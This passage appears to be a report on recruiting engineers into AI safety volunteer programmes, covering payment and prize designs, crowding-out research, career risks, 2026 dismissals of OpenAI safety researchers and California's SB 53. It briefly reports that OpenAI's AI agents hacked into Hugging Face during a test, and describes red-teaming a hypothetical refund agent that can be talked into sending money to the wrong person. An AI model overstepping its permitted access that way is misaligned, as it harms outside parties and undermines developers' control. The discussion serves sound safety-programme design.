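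Relying on volunteers to put up the pages left gaps. Only 47 per cent of developers at Google's headquarters who answered a survey usually saw a page in their toilets, compared with 78 per cent in three other offices. Volunteers went on holiday, moved buildings or left the company. Google eventually gave the job to facilities staff. A safety programme could likewise have volunteers write about what they find and paid staff distribute it.

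#### Certification for teams

The Testing Grouplet also had a scheme called Test Certified, which gave teams a series of levels to work towards. The details here come from second-hand summaries on BestHub, a site for developers. To take part, a team requested a volunteer mentor, worked through the requirements and then went through peer review. The scheme eventually had five levels. At the fifth, tests had to cover at least 60 per cent of the team's code, and developers had to add a test whenever they fixed a significant bug.

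The levels broke a vague instruction to test more into steps a team could try one at a time. They also let other teams see a team's progress. An AI company might define the first level as having one repeatable test for a serious harm, and a later level as running a set of such tests before every release.

Most projects stopped after the third level, and some slipped back, according to BestHub. Teams had less reason to keep improving once they had their certificate. Google later replaced the scheme with automated checks that measured each project daily. By then testing had become a habit for many teams, but it is unclear how much the certificates contributed, because the company was also hiring, building better tools and running the Grouplet's other activities over the same years.

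### When influence works against the programme

Colleagues can also discourage one another. Because opinion leaders tend to share their group's norms, the most trusted engineer in a team that takes pride in shipping quickly may have little patience for red-teaming. If she says at lunch that the last session wasted her afternoon, a colleague who was about to sign up may decide to wait, and in the threshold example one hesitant person was enough to stop everyone else.

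It makes sense to talk to her privately before the team receives an invitation, and to ask what would make a session worth two hours. She may be right about its faults. At Google, the editors of the toilet pages objected that a tool for generating documentation should have been a service that produced it on demand. Its creators agreed that this would probably be better but still wanted to publicise what they had, so they collected testimonials from influential developers and got their page. A safety programme could win over a sceptic's colleagues in the same way, but if the sessions are badly run, endorsements will only bring more people to them.

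Choosing leaders by rank is also a mistake, though rank has some uses. In the survey by Witschey and colleagues, hearing about security tools from managers predicted use of the tools about as well as hearing about them from other developers. Respondents also trusted the two sources about equally. This surprised the researchers because their earlier interviews had suggested less trust in managers, but they note that managers had helped distribute the survey. Responses to a statement that superiors expected developers to use the tools were the second-best predictor overall.

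Engineers may not feel free to refuse an invitation from a director. A director can do more good by giving them time to take part and letting someone the team trusts invite them. A senior engineer is a poor choice for this if nobody on the team consults her.

Finally, a group of enthusiasts may recruit only one another. If thirty volunteers each invited two people to the next session, all 60 invitations could go to existing members. Attendance might then rise because regulars come more often, even though nobody new has joined. To notice this, the organiser would have to count first-time participants and the teams they come from.

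Asking each regular to bring one outsider may not spread participation to new teams, because the newcomer would arrive in a room full of people who know each other, then return to a team where nobody else is interested in the subject. Inviting two or three people from the same new team gives each of them company at the session and someone to discuss it with afterwards.

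## Payment, prizes and recognition

Letters offering $20 drew staff to a university benefits fair, which suggests that money can bring people to an event they would otherwise skip. Payment can also change who comes and how well they work. A £50 voucher might double attendance at a red-teaming session but attract engineers who have little interest in finding faults. It might also bring in capable people who had thought the session was only for enthusiasts. The evidence comes from a university health programme, laboratory tasks, Wikipedia and security research, not from AI companies.

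### How much attendance money buys

*What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, by Jones, Molitor and Reif, reports an experiment that began at the University of Illinois in 2016. The researchers invited 12,459 employees to fill in a 15-minute health survey for a $30 gift card, and 4,834 did so. They then randomly gave 3,300 of them access to a wellness programme and kept the other 1,534 as a control group. People with access could take paid time off for a health screening and then fill in an online questionnaire about their habits. Anyone who completed both could join an activity, such as a tai chi class.

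The researchers also randomly varied how much they paid people to complete the screening and questionnaire. The table uses the rounded results in *Assessing an Illinois Workplace Wellness Program* (2018), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The last two columns are calculated from these results and count only the payments.

| Payment | Share who completed | Total paid per 100 people | Paid per extra participant |
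|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 47% | $0 | – |
| $100 | 59% | $5,900 | about $490 |
| $200 | 63% | $12,600 | about $1,700 |

The second $100 was poor value because most of it went to people who would have come for the first $100. The researchers estimated that each extra participant cost $1,750, including screening.

Nearly half came without any payment for the screening, but this rate can't be used to predict how many engineers would answer an email, because everyone in the experiment had already completed a survey for the researchers. They would also be paid $25 or $75, again chosen at random, for each activity they finished.

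Paying people to finish an activity was better value than paying them to complete the screening. People offered $75 for finishing were 12 percentage points more likely to finish an activity than people offered $25. They were also about 5 points more likely to complete the screening, presumably because they had to do that first. Paying for the screening raised the share who finished an activity by only 4 or 5 points. A safety programme that wants engineers to complete a four-session evaluation course should therefore consider spending its money on a reward for finishing rather than for signing up.

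A company may not need to keep paying the same people. Because the screening payments were randomised each year, *How Do Habits Form?* (Jones, Molitor and Reif, 2024) could test whether coming once made people more likely to come again. It found that a first screening raised later screening rates by 32 to 36 percentage points, while a second had no detectable further effect. If evaluation sessions worked the same way, a company would do best to spend its budget on newcomers. But a screening takes about 20 minutes once a year, and an engineer who has sat through one tedious evaluation shift may be less inclined to return.

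### Who came, and what they seemed to gain

Before the programme began, the people who completed the screening already differed from those who didn't. They had spent an average of $115 a month less on health care, were more likely to have entered a local running event, and were less likely to be in the lowest-paid quarter of staff. They were also less likely to work more than 50 hours a week, and Jones and colleagues suggest that giving up time may have been easier for them. Similarly, the engineers under the most delivery pressure could stay away from a safety programme even when it pays.

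Larger payments changed who took part. Participants offered $100 or $200 for the screening had previously spent $79 a month more on health care than those offered nothing for it, which suggests that the money brought in some less healthy people. That difference could just about be due to chance. Larger payments for activities instead drew in people with lower health care spending. So a reward can bring in people a programme has been missing, but who they are depends partly on what they have to do to earn it.

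The experiment also shows how large a selection effect can be. Many earlier studies of wellness programmes had compared participants with non-participants. When Jones and colleagues did the same with their own data, the programme appeared to work well. They then compared everyone who had been randomly given access with everyone who had not, and adjusted for the fact that only some of those with access took part. The table shows the first-year results from both methods, before adjustment for people's characteristics.

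| Outcome | Participants compared with non-participants | Estimate from random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending per month | $137 lower | $18 higher |
| Visits to the campus gym per year | 3.5 more | 0.1 fewer |
| Took part in the local running event | 5.9 points more likely | 0.3 points more likely |
| Left the job | 8.0 points less likely | 2.2 points less likely |

All four differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column is. Adjusting for many characteristics, including past spending and health, did not solve the problem, as participants still appeared to spend $104 a month less.

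The random comparison showed only two effects across 42 outcomes in the first year. People with access were more likely to say they had ever had a health screening, and more likely to believe that management cared about health and safety. The effect on that belief had faded by the following year. The payments raised attendance, but the programme had little measurable benefit. A company could likewise fill its red-teaming sessions by paying people to attend, yet not make its product any safer.

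### When a reward weakens interest

Suppose Ruth enjoys trying to break the refund agent and comes to every session. The company starts paying £30 a session, but the budget runs out six months later. If Ruth has come to see the sessions as paid work, she may stop coming, even though she used to come for free. Psychologists call it crowding out when a reward weakens existing interest. Self-determination theory attributes this to a loss of autonomy, because Ruth feels controlled by the payment.

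In a typical experiment, people work on an interesting puzzle, some for a reward and some without one. The researchers then leave them alone with the puzzle and measure how long they continue with no reward on offer. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) pooled 128 studies of rewards and intrinsic motivation. Rewards for working on the task reduced later voluntary activity by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing by 0.36, and rewards for doing well by 0.28. If the scores followed a bell curve, a reduction of 0.40 would mean that about 66 per cent of the unrewarded people continued longer than the average rewarded person.

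The reductions in reported interest were smaller, at 0.15 when people were rewarded for working on the task and 0.17 when they were rewarded for finishing it. By contrast, Deci and colleagues found that positive feedback increased both how much people chose to do the task and how interesting they said it was, by roughly a third of a standard deviation.

These results are compatible with the Illinois experiment, because payment can raise attendance while it lasts and still reduce the number of people who continue after it stops. A company that plans to pay for only one quarter has more reason to worry about crowding out than one that can pay indefinitely.

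#### The dispute over the evidence

Other psychologists have challenged Deci and Ryan's reading of the experiments. Cameron and Pierce pooled the research in 1994 and concluded that the harm from rewards was slight and easy to prevent. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) replied in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* that the 1994 analysis was seriously flawed. Critics then analysed the studies again and found that rewards were not harmful in general, and that rewards for dull tasks made people more willing to do them afterwards.

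Both sides agree that praise can help, and their disagreement matters less for a safety programme if the company considers how interesting each task is. Rerunning 200 set questions and scoring the answers is dull, so paying for it would destroy little enjoyment. Paying for red-teaming carries more risk because some engineers would do it for fun. These volunteers have the most interest to lose, and the programme depends on them.

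#### Quantity and quality

A payment could also affect the work itself. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014) pooled four decades of research and found that interest better predicted the quality of performance, while incentives better predicted its quantity. Interest also mattered less to performance when the incentive depended directly on results. They concluded that the two can coexist, a milder position than Deci and colleagues take. Much of this evidence is correlational, so it does not show that making engineers more interested would improve their work by any given amount.

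The pattern suggests paying for safety tasks in which more output is better. If a company needs people to score 10,000 answers against a clear guide, paying them may get the job done sooner, provided somebody checks a sample for careless scoring. But the company cannot get a new way of attacking an agent just by asking for more attempts.

A bigger prize may not produce much better work either. Irsova and other economists pooled economics experiments on financial incentives and performance. After they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the effect of incentives was weak even in the laboratory.

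### Awards with no cash value

Recognition is cheaper than payment, and one experiment suggests that it can keep new volunteers. In *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (2017), the economist Jana Gallus worked with the German-language Wikipedia, which was losing many of its new editors. She gave a purely symbolic award to randomly chosen newcomers for their contributions. Recipients were more likely to keep editing than newcomers who did not receive the award, and the difference lasted through the following four quarters.

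Most editors use pseudonyms, so the award was unlikely to help anyone's career. Gallus suggests that it may have strengthened newcomers' sense of belonging to the community. The award also came as a surprise after the work, so newcomers could not have been editing to get it. That fits the laboratory research, in which the harm came from expected rewards.

Google's badge for its Bard testers was different because the company announced it in advance to everyone who helped. A badge like that might persuade some people to take part, but Gallus's experiment didn't test this. Her newcomers had already joined, so it measured whether they stayed.

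For a safety programme, the closest equivalent would be a message to a first-time volunteer a few days after the session. "Your test caught the agent reading out another customer's address, and Anil has added it to the release checks" would give her both recognition and positive feedback. She would learn nothing about her work from a generic certificate given to everyone who attended. The organiser should ask before praising her in public, because her colleagues know who she is and the attention could help or harm her reputation with them.

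### What developers say they want

In *Engaging Company Developers in Security Research Studies*, Serafini, Horstmann and Naiakshina (2024) surveyed 340 company developers about what would persuade them to take part in academic research. They came from Europe, Asia, North America and Africa, and had worked in software for about nine years on average. The table shows the average payment they expected for taking part online.

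| Task | 15 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | $6.50 | $15.12 |
| Interview | $8.76 | $19.30 |
| Programming | $13.14 | $27.47 |
| Reviewing code | $16.32 | $35.48 |

Developers expected only a little more than twice the payment for four times the work. For 15-minute studies, developers in Asia expected less than a third of what developers elsewhere expected, so a single worldwide rate would be generous in some offices and unattractive in others.

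Of the 187 developers who had never joined a study before, 67 said they took part in this one out of general interest, 26 wanted to learn something, 25 mentioned the payment and 25 wanted to share their expertise. When asked why they had not taken part in earlier studies, 114 said nobody had invited them and 18 cited a lack of time. A recruiter should therefore make sure engineers have received a clear invitation before concluding that they need to be paid.

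Session length could be a bigger obstacle than price. Half of the developers would accept an hour of programming or code review, but only about a tenth would accept two hours. A programme built around two-hour sessions may therefore struggle to recruit, though the developers were not considering sessions in working time.

Paying people may also raise the pay they expect next time. For a 15-minute online survey, developers with experience of research studies expected $9.62 on average, against $2.67 for newcomers, and more than half of the experienced group based their expectations on earlier studies. The differences in expected pay did not meet the researchers' threshold for a reliable effect, but the possibility is still a reason to start with a modest reward that the company can afford to repeat.

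About 96 per cent of respondents said they would take part in a security study, but a recruiter should not expect a rate close to that. Serafini and colleagues found their respondents through panels run by the survey company Qualtrics, whose members had already signed up to answer surveys for cash or points. Most respondents also worked for companies that focused on security. The researchers rejected 1,556 of 2,380 otherwise eligible people for failing a programming test, so many had presumably claimed skills they lacked. The security study was also hypothetical, so respondents could say yes without committing to anything.

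#### A study is different from an employer's programme

A developer who joins a research study is helping strangers, usually once and in her own time. If she does badly, her manager doesn't have to find out, and she can decline the next invitation without explaining herself to colleagues. In a programme run by her employer, colleagues may see her mistakes, and she may find faults in a friend's work. The company also benefits directly from her work, so she may be less willing to do it as a favour.

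Employers can offer engineers time during the working day, which researchers cannot. A salaried engineer is already being paid for a two-hour session during work hours, and a $35 voucher may matter less to her than having her manager postpone another task. If the session is in the evening, the company is asking for extra work and should pay for it properly.

Respondents were most willing to accept an invitation that came through their employer. Some may have trusted their employer to choose worthwhile studies, while others may have found it hard to say no. Respondents also gave high ratings to transparency about what would happen to their data. A safety programme should tell volunteers who will see their results and whether those results can affect their performance reviews.

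### Prizes for red-teaming

A prize has to reward the faults the company most wants to know about, which can be hard to arrange. In a hypothetical example, three engineers each spend two hours attacking the refund agent. Ruth spends the whole session on one idea and finds that a stranger can talk the agent into sending him somebody else's refund. Sam finds 12 slightly different questions that make it give the wrong opening hours. Priya tries ten well-chosen attacks, all of which fail, and writes down exactly what she did. The table shows what each engineer would earn under three invented rules.

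| Rule | Ruth | Sam | Priya |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50 per finding | £50 | £600 | £0 |
| £600 per serious fault, £10 per trivial one | £600 | £120 | £0 |
| £60 for the session | £60 | £60 | £60 |

At £50 per finding, Sam earns £600 for his 12 reports and Ruth earns £50 for her one, although a single repair to the opening hours might fix everything Sam found. This gives Ruth a reason to do the same next time. If each report takes a quarter of an hour to check, Sam's reports also take up three hours of the central safety team's time, which delays the repair of the fault Ruth found. Merging reports with the same cause would reduce Sam's payment to £50, but he would still earn as much as Ruth.

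#### Paying by severity

Payment by severity looks much better in the table because the table shows a case where Ruth succeeded, but she can't know beforehand whether her idea will work. If a serious fault turns up in one session out of ten, looking for one earns her £60 per session on average, while collecting trivial faults as Sam does would earn her a dependable £120. The top prize would have to exceed £1,200 for looking for serious faults to pay better on average, and even then many people would prefer the certain money.

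It would be cheaper to stop paying for trivial faults. Volunteers could still report them, since several small failures may point to a larger one, but they would have no reason to spend the session collecting them.

Someone has to decide what counts as serious, and volunteers will argue if £600 depends on it. The organiser could publish examples beforehand, such as sending money to the wrong person, and have reviewers grade reports without knowing who wrote them. Even then, volunteers may exaggerate the harm or keep promising ideas to themselves. Splitting the prize among everyone in the session would encourage them to cooperate but give each of them less reason to try hard.

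Another problem with internal prizes is that the people who build a product can also create its faults. Anil could leave a weakness in the refund agent and tell a friend where to look. Most engineers would never do this, but a company that pays large sums for faults should not let people claim for products they work on. That rule would stop Ruth from claiming prizes for faults in her own agent, even though she knows it well and such a fault may be what first interested her. Large prizes are therefore easier to justify for specialists from outside the product team.

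#### Paying for time

A fixed reward doesn't favour trivial faults over serious ones. It also pays Priya, whose failed attacks are useful because the next tester doesn't have to repeat them and the company learns something about what the agent can withstand. Beginners may prefer it to a prize they expect an expert to win.

With a fixed payment, someone who reads email for two hours earns the same £60 as someone who does the work. The organiser could require a short record of what each person tried, which Priya would have written anyway. A fixed payment may still crowd out people's own interest in the work. In the laboratory experiments, rewards for working on a task reduced later interest at least as much as rewards for doing well.

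For most internal programmes, the best starting point is probably to give everyone two free hours in the working day and specific feedback afterwards, with no cash. Free time removes an obstacle to taking part, and the company is less likely to have to withdraw it than prizes, which end when their budget runs out. If too few people come, the company could reasonably add a small voucher for a first session, since the first payment produced most of the increase in participation in Illinois. Prizes based on the severity of the problem found make more sense for a difficult search that the company would otherwise hire an outside expert to do.

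A company that wants to know which reward suits its engineers could randomly assign some teams to receive a fixed voucher and others a prize based on the severity of the faults they find, then compare the serious faults found by each group. It should keep inviting both groups for a few months after the rewards end, because any crowding out would appear only then.

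## Career credit and the risk to a volunteer's standing

Vouchers and prizes are worth little next to a promotion, so an engineer thinking of joining a safety programme may care more about how it will affect her reputation. The same act can help or harm it. Suppose Ruth finds, four days before a release, that a stranger can talk the refund agent into sending him somebody else's money. Anil needs a week to fix the fault, so the release slips. The central safety team credits Ruth with catching a serious fault, but the director who had promised customers a date remembers her for the delay.

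The delay is easier to see than the benefit, because everyone in payments knows the release was late but nobody can name the customers who would have lost money. If the manager who writes Ruth's performance review is also responsible for the delivery date, her best find of the year could count against her.

Volunteering can also help a career. Ruth learns how to attack and test AI systems, and she meets specialists and senior managers who may think of her when the safety team has a vacancy. These gains are plausible, but nobody seems to have counted how many volunteers move into safety jobs this way. But volunteering two hours a week for six months takes 52 hours, which is more than a full working week. A colleague who doesn't volunteer could spend that time on features their manager will notice.

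### Promotion and shipping

In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) studied product managers, who set a software team's priorities and get its products ready for release. They interviewed 25 of them in the United States, mostly at technology companies, and surveyed 303 people in product roles in several countries about using generative AI responsibly.

Smith and colleagues interviewed someone they call Jae, who said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". Jae wanted a promotion but could not get one without releasing a product. This is one person's account, but the researchers report that interviewees often saw a conflict between measurable short-term results and responsible AI.

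The survey's closest question was about incentives in general. Thirty-seven per cent of respondents named a lack of incentives as a challenge, fewer than named unclear ideas of what responsibility means (77 per cent), a lack of resources or tools (46 per cent) or a lack of training (39 per cent). Twenty-seven per cent reported having no challenges, which together with the 77 per cent comes to more than 100, so either some people ticked both answers or one of the figures is wrong.

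Incentives seem to matter more for some kinds of work than others. Respondents who reported clear incentives were more likely to have done red-teaming, audits or bias tests. Incentives were not reliably linked to protecting data privacy, which one person can do without slowing a release.

Only 14 per cent of respondents, about 43 people, had done any red-teaming. The odds were 14.4 times as high at companies with a written policy on generative AI. Smith and colleagues describe this as up to fourteen times more likely, but odds and likelihood are different. If 5 per cent of people without a policy had done red-teaming, the result would imply about 43 per cent of people with one, roughly nine times the share. Companies that already do red-teaming may be more likely to write a policy, so the policy may not be the cause. A policy could still protect Ruth, because a director who dislikes the delay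 could blame the company rule instead of her.

The study is weaker evidence about engineers, because under 8 per cent of the survey respondents were product engineers and many respondents worked in industries such as manufacturing and retail. Google funded the research. The findings could still matter for engineers indirectly. For example, a product manager who needs a launch to get promoted has a reason to resist Ruth's discovery, even if Ruth's own promotion doesn't depend on shipping.

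### Winning support one person at a time

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) studied people who try to change products in companies that reward launches. They contacted more than 150 professionals and interviewed 25, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four of the 25 refused to be recorded.

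Ali and colleagues call these workers "ethics entrepreneurs", adapting a sociological term for people who try to establish a new practice inside an organisation. Product teams were mostly friendly to them, but the ethics workers usually had no authority to demand a change before a launch, so they had to persuade each team separately. Dave (all names are pseudonyms) would find out who had the most influence on a team before presenting his results. Kate rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics", and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. Ayesha needed engineers' help but had to be careful not to message them too often.

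Support that depends on personal relationships is easy to lose. Companies often reorganised their teams, and one intern had three bosses in three months. If Ruth's manager moved to another department, her two free hours might disappear, and her new manager might not know what she had found.

The ethics workers also bore much of the risk. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, said that calling loudly for "more brakes" was risky. Dave, who left a company where he had started the AI ethics work, expected that he would have to expose a problem himself and saw no protection if he did. Interviewees thought that people from marginalised groups often faced more of this pressure, partly because their own experience of discrimination made them feel they had to speak up. A recruiter who wants such people to test for bias may be asking those who would risk the most by taking part.

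These interviews cannot show how often raising a concern damages a career, and most of the interviewees had ethics jobs. A volunteer can leave the programme and keep her job, which lowers the risk. But she may have to report faults in the work of people she sits beside every day, who may have a say in her next review.

### Burnout and insecure jobs

In the 161-study review, Deng and colleagues cite six studies that link burnout to understaffed responsible AI work, where people end up doing more than their formal role requires. Volunteers do this by definition, so a programme could exhaust its most committed members by giving them more work each time they agree to help. The evidence comes from practitioners' accounts, so it gives no estimate of how many volunteers would burn out.

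The review also suggests that volunteering may not lead to a secure safety job. In three of the studies, design, user-facing and policy roles in responsible AI were fragile or lacked job security. An engineer who leaves a product team for one of these roles could be giving up a more secure position. Technical posts may be different, and research from 2024 and 2025 describes new dedicated roles. A recruiter who mentions career prospects should say how many volunteers have moved to the safety team and whether their posts were permanent.

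Eight studies in the review include practitioners who said that colleagues avoided responsible AI because other work came with more resources. Deng and colleagues report that in two studies, counting good documentation towards performance targets encouraged practitioners to keep doing this laborious task. But documentation was part of those practitioners' duties, and a volunteer's manager may have no reason to count work done for another team. Other practitioners worried that documentation would become a compliance task done with little thought.

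### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. In July, the company's AI agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a software company, during a test. Balesni and Korbak helped investigate the hack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

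The company and the employees it dismissed disagree about the reason. The table combines Forlini's report with KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* and a later Wall Street Journal report, which the Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

| Subject | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, and OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns |
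| Confidential information | They never shared it outside the company | An investigation found a "pattern of misconduct" |
| Work with METR | Korbak says that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he did it | The mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group |
| Disappearing messages on Signal, a private messaging app | Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley | OpenAI had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason |
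| Access to an executive's email | Wang says OpenAI gave this as her reason, although she had asked for the access to end | The access itself was not a problem |

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because OpenAI has not published the details of the alleged violations. The researchers say they received no written explanation. A September news report about the design of OpenAI's Astra model led to the company's leak investigation, and the researchers deny being the source of that report.

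Later in October, OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which staff from two safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed an internal culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. His allegation concerns the company's priorities and does not show why the three researchers lost their jobs.

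Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang, quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". These claims come from people in dispute with the company, and no survey of OpenAI's staff has tested them.

Any effect on volunteers is an inference, because all three researchers were full-time safety staff. An engineer who spends two hours testing a refund agent may never speak to an outside auditor or see a secret model design, but she may know less about the company's disclosure rules than a specialist. If she believes the researchers, she may think safety work puts her career at risk. Even if she believes OpenAI, she may worry about breaking a rule by accident, since she doesn't know what the three did wrong.

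A former engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, claims in a lawsuit that the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about its chatbot, Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. Potential volunteers may hear about the claim before any court has ruled on it.

### Protecting volunteers

A company can try several ways to make volunteering safer for engineers' careers. Most are suggestions from practitioners or inferences from the evidence above, and their effect on recruitment is unknown.

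#### Credit in reviews

A company could let the safety team contribute to a volunteer's performance review. Salesforce's *Responsible AI Matters* describes a 2022 workshop of 24 practitioners from 17 organisations. Participants argued that companies should reward product managers and engineers who stop unethical features from launching, even if this reduces revenue. They also warned that incentives can cause unintended behaviour and that people may stop doing the work when the reward ends.

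Rewarding Ruth for each launch she stops would give her a reason to exaggerate faults, as would a prize for finding severe ones. Crediting her for careful testing, even when it finds nothing, would be better. The safety team could write two or three sentences about what she tried, how well she recorded it and what the product team learned.

Credit will not help much if the people who decide promotions ignore it. A company could ask them to explain how they weighed safety work in each case. But if engineers come to believe they need safety work for promotion, they will no longer feel free to decline it.

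#### A second reporting line

Under this arrangement, Ruth would still answer to her manager for payments work but would report safety faults to the central team. If her manager wanted to release the agent anyway, she wouldn't have to argue with him alone, because the safety lead could take the decision to someone senior to them both. The safety lead could also write the note for Ruth's review.

A second reporting line to the safety lead only works if the lead has some authority. Ali and colleagues found that ethics workers often lacked it, so a volunteer could end up reporting to someone no better able to delay a launch than she is. Her manager might also see the second line as a way of going behind his back, so he should agree to it before she joins.

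Large companies may offer anonymous channels too. Participants at the Salesforce workshop mentioned anonymous ethics hotlines as one way for employees to report possible harms. But anonymity is hard to keep in a small team. If Ruth is the only person who tested the refund agent on Tuesday, her teammates will know she reported the fault on Wednesday.

#### Shared authorship

Ruth's report could carry several names, including Anil's for the repair. That would spread any blame for the delay and give the product team some of the credit. It also suits Kate's approach of presenting the work as a way to improve the product.

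Sharing credit leaves less for each person. A promotion panel may assume that the most senior author did the work, so the report should state what each person contributed. Anil might also ask Ruth to soften her description of the fault before he agrees to put his name on the report. She should be able to send her original notes to the safety team without his approval.

#### Written rules on disclosure

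Korbak has called for clear rules on how staff may communicate with auditors. Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives one example of such rules. According to the Hindustan Times, METR's staff get access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic told its employees to share information with them, except for certain categories such as model architectures (the internal designs of its models).

Rules also need to cover how people communicate, because an engineer who has permission to discuss a subject could still get into trouble for using the wrong app. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Investigators later asked to see his Signal messages with Greenblatt.

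A written rule will not prevent every dispute. OpenAI says its policies are clear, but the researchers deny breaking them. In an earlier dispute that was also about sharing material with outsiders, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak, but he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Volunteers need a named person who can answer questions in writing before they share anything.

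Strict secrecy makes it harder for volunteers to get credit. A volunteer who tests an unreleased model may be unable to tell her manager what she found or mention it in a job application. The safety team could give her an approved summary that describes her skills without revealing what she found.

#### Legal protection

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, prohibits retaliation against employees responsible for assessing or managing AI risks if they report safety concerns internally or to regulators, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. Large developers must also maintain anonymous reporting channels.

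Volunteers' position is less certain. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects all employees who report a violation of its requirements, but protects only "covered employees" when they report a catastrophic risk that does not involve a violation. The protection applies only to people whose employment contracts fall under California law.

The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Someone who spends two hours a week checking whether a powerful model can escape its developer's control is assessing such a risk, but she may not be responsible for doing so, since she can stop whenever she likes. LawAI calls the scope of the term ambiguous.

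Many faults that volunteers find would not count as catastrophic. A refund sent to the wrong customer, for example, is very unlikely to qualify. The protection Fisher Phillips describes also does not clearly extend to a volunteer who takes her concern to an outside research group. Two studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues recommend external routes for raising concerns when internal ones fail, but how non-profits or journalists could support these routes remains an open question.

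Even a volunteer with legal protection may struggle to use it. A company can give another reason for dismissing her, and she may have to fight a long case to challenge it. She would find it even harder to prove that a manager passed her over for promotion because of a delayed launch. A company that asks volunteers to test its most dangerous models could promise them in writing the same protection as its safety staff. It could also have someone outside their reporting line review any dismissal or poor appraisal that follows a safety report.

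## Designing training, red-teaming and evaluation work that volunteers can do

An engineer with protected time and a written promise against retaliation still needs useful work for two hours a week. If the work requires a month of preparation or access she can't get, she will spend her sessions waiting. The table proposes a first task for each kind of work, using Ruth's refund agent as the example. The proposals draw mostly on interviews with AI practitioners and on trials of security workshops in ordinary software teams.

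| | Training | Red-teaming | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest useful task | Work out with two teammates whom the product could harm | Look for one kind of failure for an hour and record what happened | Write one test, with a rule for passing |
| Skill | Knowing the product | Knowing the product, and persistence | Enough programming to run an existing test |
| Access | Nothing beyond her ordinary job | A test copy of the agent with invented customers | The same copy, plus records of earlier runs |
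| Help on hand | A facilitator in the room | An experienced tester beside her | A reviewer who has written tests before |
| What she hears afterwards | Which concerns became planned work | Whether others could repeat the fault, and who will repair it | Whether the test caught anything in later versions |

### How engineers learn without a course

Many people who work on responsible AI taught themselves. Madaio, Kapania and colleagues (2024), in *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job*, interviewed 16 practitioners who had done such work and 24 people who had created training for practitioners. Most had learned on the job by searching their company's internal pages, taking online courses, reading books and research papers, or following people on social media.

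Many people worried about whether they could trust what they found, and they also needed to know what to search for. One educator doubted that a new employee would think to search for "responsible AI", since the company had earlier used "fairness" and possibly "human-centered ML". A programme could easily fix both problems with a single page of reliable material that includes the older names, provided somebody keeps it up to date.

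Others learned from colleagues, through team chats, reading groups and casual conversation. Some ended up teaching the subject while still learning it. Solyst, Wilcox and Madaio (2025), in *The Conduit by which Change Happens*, held workshops with 21 educators in industry and found that people keep learning from one another as they work. But this depends on having helpful colleagues, and Madaio and colleagues' interviewees described people with no time to teach, disagreements about values, and difficulty educating their own managers.

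Of the 40 interviewees, 35 were in the United States, and all 16 practitioners had some experience of responsible AI. The interviews therefore describe how interested people learn, and an engineer who sees no reason to care about the subject is unlikely to look for a reading list.

### What to teach live

The educators generally preferred live teaching in small groups. Learners were more likely to turn up when an instructor expected them, and they could ask questions. But employers wanted courses that large numbers of staff could take quickly. One educator said, "self-study scales, that's the main asset of it". Another had to design an exercise that anyone could finish in 45 minutes to an hour.

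The pressure to teach at scale also affected what people taught. Calculations are easy to mark, so courses often focused on measuring a model's performance for different groups. One educator had learners reproduce a method for removing gender bias from a model's numerical representations of words. The educator worried that learners would conclude that linear algebra could solve gender bias, but thought they might not have cared about the subject at all without the exercise.

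Many learners wanted exact instructions for passing their company's review. Educators feared that such instructions would turn the work into box-ticking, since the right answer often depends on the product and its users.

A volunteer programme could sensibly teach facts through self-study and judgement in live sessions. Ruth can read on her own about how to open a test account or report a fault. Arguing about a real case makes it easier to learn how to decide whether the agent should refuse a refund when it is unsure who owns a card. She could also use the live session to practise telling Anil that his release has a serious fault, because practitioners in the interviews felt unprepared to raise concerns with colleagues and managers.

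### Moral imagination workshops

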